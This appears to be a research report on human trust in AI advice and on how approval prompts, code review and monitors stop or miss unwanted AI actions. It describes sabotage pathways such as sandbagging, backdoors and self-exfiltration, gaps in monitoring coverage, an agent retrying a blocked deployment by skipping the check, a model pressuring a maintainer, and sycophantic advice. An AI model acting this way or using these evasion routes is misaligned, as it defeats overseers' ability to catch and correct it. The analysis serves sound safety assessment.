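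Advice had less effect in a donation experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they pledged £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show that ChatGPT had no effect, since the results are compatible with it changing the average pledge by anything from a decrease of about £10 to an increase of about £1.

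ChatGPT may have changed little because it mostly agreed with people. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 in all 20 attempts, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70. A participant who planned to give £30 and then gave £30 could truthfully report following advice that agreed with that plan, although the advice had changed nothing.

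*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the third experiment, which covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large Chinese hospital. The researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot to consult before seeing their doctor. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of patients with access used it, but the offer still reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

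If the offer affected only the patients who used the chatbot, the change among users was about six times as large, with prescriptions falling by 27 points and tests rising by 16. Patients could not prescribe medicines or order tests themselves, so the advice took effect when a patient raised it and a doctor agreed. The changes were concentrated among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input.

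In the hospital study's survey, patients with access to the chatbot expressed less intention to follow their doctor's advice. But according to hospital records, they kept appointments, bought medicines and completed tests about as often as other patients. The survey samples were small, so the fall in intention is uncertain. Still, a researcher with only the survey would have concluded that the chatbot made patients less compliant.

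### How to measure default trust in advice

Measuring default trust would require an experiment that varies the quality of the advice and observes what people do with it. For example, researchers could recruit people who are about to choose a new mobile phone plan and are willing to share the contract they sign. The model would recommend a suitable plan to one group and a plan that costs more but offers nothing extra to a second. A third group would receive no recommendation. The model would give each recommendation in one sentence, without reasons, to minimize persuasion.

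The third group is necessary because some people choose bad plans without any help:

**share moved by poor advice = share choosing the poor plan after the advice − share choosing it without advice**

If 40% of people chose the poor plan when the model recommended it and 10% chose it without advice, the poor advice swayed 30% of people. Repeating the calculation for the good plan would show whether people can tell good advice from poor. If the good advice also swayed 30%, people were probably accepting recommendations without judging them. If it swayed 60%, they were noticing at least some of the bad recommendations. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30%.

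Ethics limits these experiments. The researchers could refund anyone who overpaid for a phone plan, but they could not recommend a harmful drug or the end of a good marriage to see who followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues write that deliberately varying the severity of people's problems or the stakes of the advice would be ethically very challenging. An acceptable experiment can therefore test how people respond to bad advice on small matters, where they may have little reason to check it. To avoid making participants suspicious, researchers would also have to ask for consent in general terms and explain the rest afterwards.

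Parts of such an experiment already exist. On the last day of their trial, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of which were impossible. Participants believed that a bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ideas. Those who had used a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. The task is safe because accepting a bad idea has no consequences, but this also means it reveals little about decisions that matter to people. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. This is some evidence that people don't accept all the advice they are given, at least when the fault is visible in the text.

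The pension experiment avoids the ethical problem by using two defensible recommendations. This design can measure how far people follow a model's advice, but not whether they would reject bad advice.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Researchers can also look for bad outcomes that have already occurred. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't match their values.

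A conversation rarely shows a person's real values, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. The study counted a case as actualised only if the conversation contained signs that the effect had occurred, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Category | What creates the potential | Severe potential | Actualised |
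|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model confirms or encourages false beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the model | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the model | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last two columns are separate counts, because cases with only moderate potential could also be actualised. To produce the figures, one Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. Because of Anthropic's privacy rules, the researchers worked from summaries of similar conversations instead of reading users' messages.

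Action distortion is the category closest to following advice. Its most common form was "complete scripting", in which the model writes something for the user to use as it stands. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, and the model supplied the exact wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. Users appeared to send these messages with little or no change.

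Another summary describes about 50 cases where people sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had written or coached. Many said they had sent the message, and they often regretted it immediately. One said, "I should have listened to my own intuition". These 50 are one group of similar cases, while the overall rate of 0.018% corresponds to about 270 conversations.

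The researchers analysed 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, about 49 times the number of actualised cases they recorded. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development, the most common subject.

### Why a log misses most of what happens next

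Suppose someone asks Claude for a message to a former partner and sends it. The message starts a quarrel that the sender would have avoided by using their own words. The conversation log ends with the draft, so it doesn't show the quarrel. For the case to count as actualised action distortion, the sender has to realise that the message was a mistake, return to the same conversation and say so, and the classifying model has to recognise what they mean.

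Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their rates as a likely lower bound. If one in ten people who regretted acting on Claude's words returned to tell it, the true rate of action distortion would be ten times as high, or 0.18%. Nobody knows the real share. People who are angry with the model may be especially likely to return, while people who are ashamed of what they did, or busy dealing with it, may not return.

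Mistakes by the classifying model could also make the figure too high. If it wrongly detected regret in 1% of the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential, about 130 cases would be false, nearly half of the 270 it counted. The researchers warn that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

Regret is also a poor sign of false beliefs. The people in the study who adopted conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement mostly kept believing them, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the share of positive ratings was higher than average for those with actualised reality distortion and lower for those with actualised action distortion, presumably because users in the second group knew something had gone wrong. A company that relied on complaints would sooner find the messages users regretted than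 their false beliefs.

A log can also miss good outcomes. A user who sends a message Claude wrote and is happy with the result has followed the model completely, but this by itself isn't disempowerment under the study's definition. The study's rates therefore don't measure how often people do what Claude suggests.

### Why high compliance and little recorded harm can coexist

The 75.6% is a share of people who had just discussed a personal problem, while the 0.018% is a share of all conversations, including those about code and homework. Comparing them requires knowing how many conversations involve personal advice. Anthropic examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in roughly 38,000 of them, or 6%, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of these and relationships 12%, according to the University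 of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*.

Applying these shares to the sample of 1.5 million gives a rough comparison:

| | Conversations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 1,500,000 | Sharma and colleagues |
| User asks for personal advice | about 90,000 | 6%, from Anthropic |
| User follows some of it | about 68,000 | 75.6%, from Luettgau and colleagues |
| Signs of action distortion | about 270 | 0.018%, from Sharma and colleagues |

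Even if all 270 cases came from people who had asked for personal advice, they would make up 0.4% of those who followed it. If the log missed nine cases out of ten, the share would be 4%. Either figure is compatible with three-quarters of people following advice, if most of the advice is sound.

The comparison mixes different models and users, and a real request for advice may be much shorter than a 20-minute conversation. It also depends on what counts as bad advice. Luettgau and colleagues looked for departures from professional best practice and found very few. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic finding that Claude was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, in 9% of conversations about personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships. Such advice can be harmless, but a person who acts on it after hearing only their own side of a quarrel may damage a relationship without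 blaming the model.

Surveys show that many people are willing to take advice from AI. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, report that 31% of regular users turn to language models for personal and emotional support. Of all respondents, 67% said they trust the models for information about health, and 38% for advice on relationships. In the AI Security Institute's trial, about 70% of the people who discussed relationships reported following the advice. They had chosen the subject themselves, so they may have been more open to advice than the public. But people may also act on advice from a source they would not say they trust.

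Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates in the table, users would follow some personal advice after about 4.5 million of those conversations, and about 18,000 would contain signs of action distortion. If the model began giving bad advice, the number of people who acted on it could be anywhere between those two figures, or lower, depending on how many noticed. No experiment has yet measured what share of people would notice bad advice about decisions that matter.

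## How risk assessments count actions taken through people

A company that assesses the dangers of a new model has to judge how often people would notice bad code, false results or harmful advice, even where nobody has measured it. The assessment usually starts from a threat model, which describes what could cause a particular harm, with which resources and by which steps. For example, a family might worry that a burglar will climb through the back window while they are on holiday. They then know which window to lock, but not how likely a burglary is.

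Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight pathways by which an AI model inside an organisation could contribute to a catastrophe. In six of them, someone would normally have to accept the model's code, data, research results or advice. Anthropic divides the risk into factors and rates them in words such as "low", but the human pass-through rate is not one of these factors.

### A model inside an organisation

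In Anthropic's threat model, an AI model has powerful affordances within an organisation. Acting on its own, it uses them to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. For instance, a model that helps with safety research could alter the results so that the company trusts a dangerous successor.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 called this threat sabotage and tied its likelihood to human review. It considered a serious impact "very unlikely" if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight. The two cases differ in the models' ability as well as the amount of review, so they don't show how much review alone reduces the risk.

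The February threat model also included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August model excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. It therefore leaves out accidents like the deletion of Grigorev's database. Evidence from accidents is still relevant to the pathways, because a reviewer who approves commands without reading them will let through both mistakes and deliberate attacks.

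### The eight pathways

Anthropic names the pathways in the first column. The last column follows from how each would work.

| Pathway | What the model would do | What a person would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Hold back effort across many tasks | Weak results, as the best the model can do |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Falsify or skew particular pieces of work | A false result |
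| Code backdoors | Hide weaknesses that a later model could exploit | The code, unless software merges it automatically |
| Poisoned training data | Plant examples that shape a future model | The data, perhaps in bulk |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy itself to outside computers and run there | Possibly nothing |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without permission | Possibly nothing |
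| Undermining research at other AI developers | Tamper with another company's work | Code or results, at that company |
| Undermining government decisions | Distort the analysis that officials rely on | Advice |

A model could copy itself or run in secret by purely technical means, but either would be easier with a password someone had given it for another job.

Human reviewers have trouble catching sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse work than it could, because they see nothing to refuse. Each piece of work may be correct, and only someone who knew how much better it could have been would notice the missing effort. Measuring how often reviewers let dangerous commands through therefore does little to show how often they would miss sandbagging.

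Advice to a government depends on people more than any of the other seven channels, since it has no effect until an official acts on it. The pension experiment showed that a recommendation can shift people's choices even without a convincing explanation. But officials usually have colleagues and procedures that a person choosing a pension lacks, so their pass-through rate could be quite different.

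### How Anthropic divides the expected harm

Anthropic wants to estimate the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour after its precautions have done what they can. The August assessment concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic argues separately that little risk comes from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose, or from routes outside the eight pathways. It divides the rest among three kinds of misalignment, each with its own product:

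**risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented**

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of its likelihood and harm | Would precautions prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known, because there is reason to think it exists | Examples have occurred, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive, appearing across many kinds of input | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
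| Unknown, severe and context-dependent, appearing in conditions that tests could miss | Expected harm is low | Likely |

A human reviewer's pass-through rate belongs in the last factor of the product, along with automated monitoring, security barriers and the chance to repair damage. A single rating of "likely" for all of these does not show how much of the protection comes from people.

Anthropic argues that a misaligned model trying to cause reversible harm inside the company would probably make many attempts, many of them where monitors could see them, and that the monitors would probably detect at least one, after which staff could limit the harm.

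The same reasoning applies to human reviewers. Suppose they stop one in five harmful code changes and a model submits ten. If each decision is independent, the reviewers have an 89% chance of stopping at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but on average eight get through. Over repeated attempts, reviewers are therefore much better at discovering that a model is misaligned than at preventing what it does. That may be enough if staff can find and remove the changes that got through, but not if a single success does permanent damage. Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible harm.

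Even the 89% is probably too high. Ten changes by one model may all hide their purpose in the same way, so a reviewer who misses the first is likely to miss the rest. A reviewer who stops one must also recognise it as sabotage, since one who takes it for an ordinary bug will send it back for repair and raise no alarm. Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misaligned behaviour, so a single detection may not lead anyone to discover the dangerous kind.

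### Where people still review

At Anthropic, another model often reviews code changes. Claude Opus 4.8 checks pull requests for signs of sabotage and similar problems, and Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most internal code review. If he is right, the reviewing model's pass-through rate matters most for code backdoors at Anthropic. That model may read every line without tiring, but it could share blind spots with the closely related model that wrote the code.

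People also review cases at the end of Anthropic's monitoring process. Researchers read about 50 a week, and they see only what automated software passes on to them. Monitors first examine logged activity after the fact, at rates that depend on the type of activity. One monitor covers 25% of the potentially impactful actions taken through the most common coding-agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Other software then filters out false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, according to Mowshowitz, this filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems.

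Advice may get even less scrutiny. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's description as excluding steps where the model uses no tools, on the theory that they cannot be dangerous. He objects that a model could use such steps to make plans or persuade the user. Anthropic samples another 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently, so this would cover at most one step in 5,000. The theory is reasonable for a model that can act only through software, but advice can cause harm without any tools if the reader acts on it.

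### The reviewer as a target

In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing pressured the maintainer of a real software project to accept its code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines the incident. A maintainer decides which changes a project accepts, which makes them both a safeguard against bad code and a person worth influencing.

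A risk assessment therefore can't treat the pass-through rate as a fixed property of the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer stops 90% of a model's honest mistakes but only 10% of the harmful changes the model actively tries to get accepted. If 99 of every 100 unwanted changes are honest mistakes, the reviewer catches 89% overall. That figure describes the reviewer's daily work well, but it is far too high for Anthropic's threat model, which covers only the deliberate harmful changes.

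Most planted-request experiments measure default trust, since the request appears and the participant answers it. A model that also argues with, flatters or hurries the reviewer would probably get more requests approved, unless the pressure made the reviewer suspicious. Claude Code's auto mode guards against such persuasion by hiding the agent's commentary from the classifier, but a maintainer who discusses changes with contributors doesn't have that protection.

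### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Much work on the risk of losing control of AI focuses on what models can do and what they are inclined to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, November 2025) adds three factors outside the model: its deployment context (where and for what purpose people use it), its affordances, and its permissions (what it may do with those affordances).

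A hospital's scheduling office might use an AI assistant. The office is the assistant's deployment context, and the assistant's connection to the hospital calendar is an affordance. Its permissions might let it propose a new time for an operation but not change the booking. The hospital can tighten the context, affordances or permissions without first finding out how capable or well-behaved the model is. This is the framework's main attraction, since propensity is so hard to measure. The framework doesn't by itself give the chance of harm.

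The three factors are also less independent when users can change them, as in the manipulation that Stix and colleagues warn about. If a receptionist can let the assistant change bookings by pressing "always allow", an assessment should count that permission as available to the model from the start. The assistant may get it without manipulating anyone, as with the standing permissions in Claude Code and OpenClaw.

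The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps AI companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix to its safety and security chapter lists the "level of human oversight" and the numbers of business users and end-users under the heading "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources". It is unclear from this heading whether oversight and user numbers are affordances or other sources of risk. Sharkey and colleagues tied affordances to user numbers more clearly.

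In an estimate, more users would increase the number of requests, and better oversight would lower the pass-through rate. But the level of oversight can't be used as that rate, because a human can approve every action without reading any.

### Criticism of Anthropic's argument

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's division of the risk an "accounting identity". It has to hold, because every case of misalignment is either known or unknown and either pervasive or context-dependent, but that doesn't help anyone measure the parts. The formula for effects through a human channel also has to hold, and it is useful only where someone can supply the factors.

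Mowshowitz also objects that the factors depend on one another. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that its precautions would prevent catastrophic harm even from pervasive, undiscovered misalignment. He disagrees, because misalignment that had escaped every test would probably escape the precautions too. This is a strong objection, and Anthropic partly allows for it by giving this case a weaker rating than the other two. The objection also applies to human reviewers, because a model that had fooled the researchers who tested it would be more likely than most to fool the person reading its code.

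Much of Anthropic's case rests on not having seen signs of serious misalignment, which is good evidence only if Anthropic would have noticed them. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. He also doubts that ruling out eight pathways rules out all others, since Anthropic both chose the eight and argued against them.

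METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Such a review can test the assessment's reasoning but can't establish how often Anthropic's staff catch bad code.

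### Words or numbers

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but allowed for greater uncertainty. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium" and notes that none of these words has a strict definition. On its page about the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, Anthropic says that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", which overstates the precision of a rating like "low".

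The case for numbers is that words can hide large disagreements, especially when an argument multiplies them. Suppose harm is scored from 0 to 1 and all three factors in Anthropic's product are "low". A reader who takes "low" to mean 10% gets a risk of one in 1,000, while one who takes it to mean 1% gets one in a million. Both could accept every sentence of the argument without noticing that their conclusions differ by a factor of 1,000.

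A numerical threshold can reveal a disagreement that the word "low" would hide. For example, Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that its models had already crossed the threshold.

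But the threshold was ambiguous even though it used a number. Readers pointed out that its wording could mean a doubling in either the progress of AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic had to explain that it meant the progress of AI capabilities.

The main argument against using numbers is that weak ones make an estimate look more precise than it is. For example, nobody has measured how often officials would act on analysis that a model had distorted. An assessor who used the 86.4% pass-through rate from Anthropic's tester experiment instead would be assuming that officials treat policy advice the way testers treat shell commands in a practice environment.

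Giving a range is more honest, but the range can be too wide to support firm conclusions. Suppose that between one in a million and one in 1,000 of a model's requests are deliberately harmful, and that human reviewers let through 10% to 90% of those. The share of requests that are harmful and get through is then between one in 10 million and nine in 10,000, a 9,000-fold range. Knowing exactly what share the reviewers let through would narrow the range only ninefold, because most of the uncertainty is about how often the model makes harmful requests.

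The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes the report's verbal ratings as its least interesting content and the accounts of incidents as more useful. In one incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover these agents, so staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. If so, this was an honest mistake, and the misalignment threat model would exclude it even though it revealed a standing grant of permissions that a misaligned model could have used.

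The EU code accepts risk estimates in numbers, words or both, and using both suits the present evidence best. Companies can state what range of probabilities they mean by "low" and give measured rates for the factors they can measure, such as human review. For example, Anthropic could plant 400 harmless but visibly flawed code changes among its real ones without telling the reviewers, then report the share that got through separately for human reviewers and for models. If each group reviewed all 400, each share would have a margin of error of at most about five percentage points.

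## A worked estimate across the channels

Suppose a company has 1,000 developers, and each developer's coding agent makes 50 requests a day, or 50,000 in all. The company is invented, but its two main rates come from real users and testers of Claude Code. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, so assume that 25% of the company's requests run with no prompt. For the rest, assume the 86.4% pass-through rate of the testers in the approval experiment. The share of unwanted requests that take effect is then

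**0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864 = 0.898, or about 90%**

The 25% is a share of sessions, while the calculation should use a share of requests, but this makes little difference. If bypass sessions contained three times as many requests as other sessions, half of all requests would run without a prompt, and the result would rise only to 93%.

The calculation also treats paid testers in a practice environment as if they were employees, which could matter more. Employees who stand to lose their own work might catch half of the dangerous requests they see, which would make the result 62.5%. Allow-rules would raise the result, because the calculation assumes that everyone outside bypass mode sees every prompt, and nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users have a rule that in effect allows any shell command.

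### Changing one input at a time

| Change to the first estimate | Calculation | Share that takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864 | 90% |
| Developers catch 5%, as testers did late in a session | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.95 | 96% |
| Developers catch half | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Developers catch everything they see | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0 | 25% |
| Automated review with an 11% miss rate replaces the prompts | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11 | 33% |
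| The same automated review covers all requests | 0.11 | 11% |
| A later check undoes half of the effects | 0.898 × 0.5 | 45% |

The product's default setting can affect the result more than how careful individual users are. Developers would have to catch 89% of the dangerous requests they see to match automated review of the same requests. Even if they caught every dangerous request they were shown, 25% would still get through, because bypass mode shows no prompts.

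A company's administrators can make auto mode the default for everyone, according to Anthropic. While auto mode is on, it ignores allow-rules broad enough to run any code, so changing the default also suspends many of the standing permissions users had granted. But users can still switch modes after a session starts, so unless the company also blocks bypass mode, the result would probably be between 11% and 33%.

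Changing one input at a time can hide how the inputs affect each other. For example, bypass mode does the most damage in a company whose other checks work well. Doubling the share of requests that run without a prompt, from 25% to 50%, raises the first estimate by only three percentage points, because the prompts stopped so little. With automated review in place of the prompts, the same change raises the result from 33% to 55.5%.

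The assumption that a later check undoes half of the effects has some support. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With no approval step, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. With a system that showed the agent what had changed after each command and let it undo the change, 35.3% did. On a second set of tasks, which included leaks, the undo system did no better than having no approval step (21.2% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7%), since an agent can't take back a password it has already sent. The company should therefore halve its estimate for damaged files but not for leaked secrets.

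### Adding two more channels

The company's agents also open 500 pull requests a day. Suppose that the company merges 20% of them unread, within the 5% to 40% range estimated for public projects, and that reviewers miss half of the unwanted changes in the rest, which is a guess. The pass-through rate for code review is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

Another 200 employees have connected a personal agent such as OpenClaw to company accounts, and each agent takes 100 actions a day. The pass-through rate is 100% for anything the credentials allow, because nobody decides on the individual actions. Ma and colleagues found that OpenClaw users mostly chose what it could access when they installed it. Access control failures were also the largest group of weaknesses, at 35.3%, in the security reports that Akhond and colleagues collected from OpenClaw users. One user's agent began sending messages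 on Discord and Instagram without permission.

To compare the channels, suppose that one in 100,000 commands and account actions is unwanted. A pull request contains the work of about 100 requests, so suppose that one in 1,000 pull requests includes an unwanted change. Over 250 working days, the company would see:

| Channel | Items a year | Unwanted | Pass-through rate | Unwanted effects a year |
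|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 12.5 million | 125 | 89.8% | 112 |
| Pull requests | 125,000 | 125 | 60% | 75 |
| Standing credentials | 5 million | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Total | | 300 | 79% | 237 |

The expected effects can be added because each unwanted action takes effect through only one channel. An edit that does harm only after someone merges it is counted under pull requests, even if the developer also approved it at a prompt. Counting it in both rows would inflate the total.

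If the company moved all its commands to auto mode, unwanted effects from commands would fall from 112 to 14, a drop of 88%. The total would fall by only about 40%, to 139, and pull requests would become the largest source.

### When one action has to pass several checks

When a single action has to get past several checks, the pass-through rates multiply. Suppose an agent writes a script that would delete customer records. Someone has to read and merge the script, then someone has to approve the command that runs it. If readers miss half of such scripts and approvers miss 86.4% of such commands, both checks fail 43% of the time, provided the failures are unrelated.

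If the same person checks both the script and the command, the two checks may well be related, because a developer who is too tired to read the script is probably also too tired to read the command. In about 40% of the merged agent pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the only human in the discussion was the developer who had set the agent to work.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have a standard way to allow for this. If *k* is the chance that a fresh person would miss the problem at the second check, and *a* is the degree of dependence between the checks, then

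**chance of missing the second after missing the first = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k***

The method, published in 1983, sets *a* at 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. The table applies these values to the company's two checks and to a pair of much better ones:

| Dependence | Company's checks (missing 50% and 86.4%) | Two good checks (each missing 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 1.0% |
| Low (5%) | 44% | 1.5% |
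| Moderate (14.3%) | 44% | 2.3% |
| High (50%) | 47% | 5.5% |
| Complete (100%) | 50% | 10% |

Dependence hardly changes the estimate for the company, because its approvers stop very little. Where the checks are good, ignoring dependence could make the estimate ten times too low.

The values of *a* have little evidence behind them. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) notes that THERP's creators gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them later. Yang and Park estimated *a* for eight pairs of tasks that students performed on a reactor simulator and got values from 20% to 100%. These estimates are rough because each rests on only one or two cases in which a student failed both tasks, but all are higher than THERP's "low" and "moderate" values.

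AI reviewers can share blind spots too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and calculated how often both accepted a false one. For miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

**chance that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))**

The correlation between the models' written answers was about 0.25. Suppose the company has an AI reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous commands and adds a second that misses 10%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same command 1.1% of the time. A correlation of 0.25 between their misses raises that to 3.4%. The joint miss rate cannot exceed 10%, the miss rate of the better reviewer.

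Choosing models from different developers may not help much. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind also soon stops helping. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth at most two independent opinions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that without a written specification to check against, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

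### Repeated attempts

An agent that fails once can try again. If a developer catches 13.6% of dangerous requests and each request is independent, the chance of catching two in a row is 0.136², or 1.8%. At least one of the two gets through 98.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% for a single request.

The equation from Gorbett and colleagues also gives the chance that a developer catches both of an agent's attempts. That chance is 7.7% if the correlation between the attempts is 0.5, and 13.6% if it is 1. At a correlation of 1, some developers catch every attempt and the others catch none, so trying again doesn't help the agent. Correlation therefore makes one check more effective against two attempts, although it makes two checks less effective against one attempt.

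An agent's second try often differs from its first. In one case Anthropic describes, a check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A developer who had recognised the first danger might not recognise a new version of it, and the correlation would then be low or even negative. But a developer who has just refused something may read the next prompt more carefully.

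Auto mode limits repeated attempts by returning the decision to the user after three blocks in a row. With an 11% miss rate and independent tries, at least one of three attempts gets past the classifier 29.5% of the time. In the other 70.5% of cases, the user starts seeing prompts again. If the user approves the next attempt at the testers' rate, the overall chance of success is

**0.295 + 0.705 × 0.864 = 0.904, or about 90%**

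This is almost exactly the company's first estimate. Even if the classifier blocked all three attempts whenever it blocked the first, the chance would be 88%. The classifier adds little protection against a persistent agent unless users read these prompts more carefully than the testers did. But blocked agents usually try a safer approach, so most should give up earlier. When nobody is at the keyboard, Claude Code ends the session instead of asking.

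### From affordance to expected incidents

Turning the 90% into expected incidents requires a propensity. The table shows the results for commands at three assumed values:

| Share of requests that are unwanted | Attempts a year | Take effect with prompts (89.8%) | Take effect with auto mode for all (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 12,500 | 11,225 | 1,375 |
| One in 100,000 | 125 | 112 | 14 |
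| One in 10 million | 1.25 | 1.1 | 0.14 |

The result is proportional to each factor, so doubling the number of developers or the propensity would double the number of incidents. For the bottom row, the chance of having any incident is a more useful measure. An average of 1.1 incidents a year means about a two-in-three chance of at least one that year, and 0.14 means a 13% chance. Switching to auto mode divides the number of incidents by eight, while the highest of the three propensities is 10,000 times the lowest.

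OpenAI has published figures that help narrow this range. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the company monitored tens of millions of records of agents' coding work inside OpenAI. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert for possible misalignment, and no real conversation triggered the most serious kind. The moderate alerts therefore occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records. If each record contained ten requests, the rate per request would be between one in 100,000 and one in a million, which is between the middle and bottom rows.

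Many of those alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the system, so the real rate was lower. But the monitor may have missed some cases, and honest mistakes, which are probably much more common than misalignment, would add to the total.

### Biases in the estimate

The planted commands in the approval experiment were clearly dangerous, but real ones often look routine. When Wu, Chen and colleagues ran their 102 tasks with hidden harm under auto mode, 62.7% ended in harm, only about an eighth less than the 71.6% with no approval. They ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the version customers use may do better. If it doesn't, replacing the company's prompts with auto mode would leave the result at about 91% for requests of this kind, instead of 33%. The first estimate is much less sensitive to this bias, since it is already 90% and can't go above 100%.

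When the researchers replaced the classifier with a system that first ran each command in a disposable copy of the project and judged its effects, far fewer of the same tasks ended in harm (6.9%).

A capable model might also choose requests that are likely to be approved. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of dangerous request, and a reviewer misses 5% of nine kinds and 65% of the tenth. The average miss rate is 11%, but a model that has learned which kind works could make only that kind of request, and the reviewer would miss 65% of them. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, wrote attacks to find such weaknesses in auto mode. According to Anthropic, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. A model that kept looking for new weaknesses could raise the rate again.

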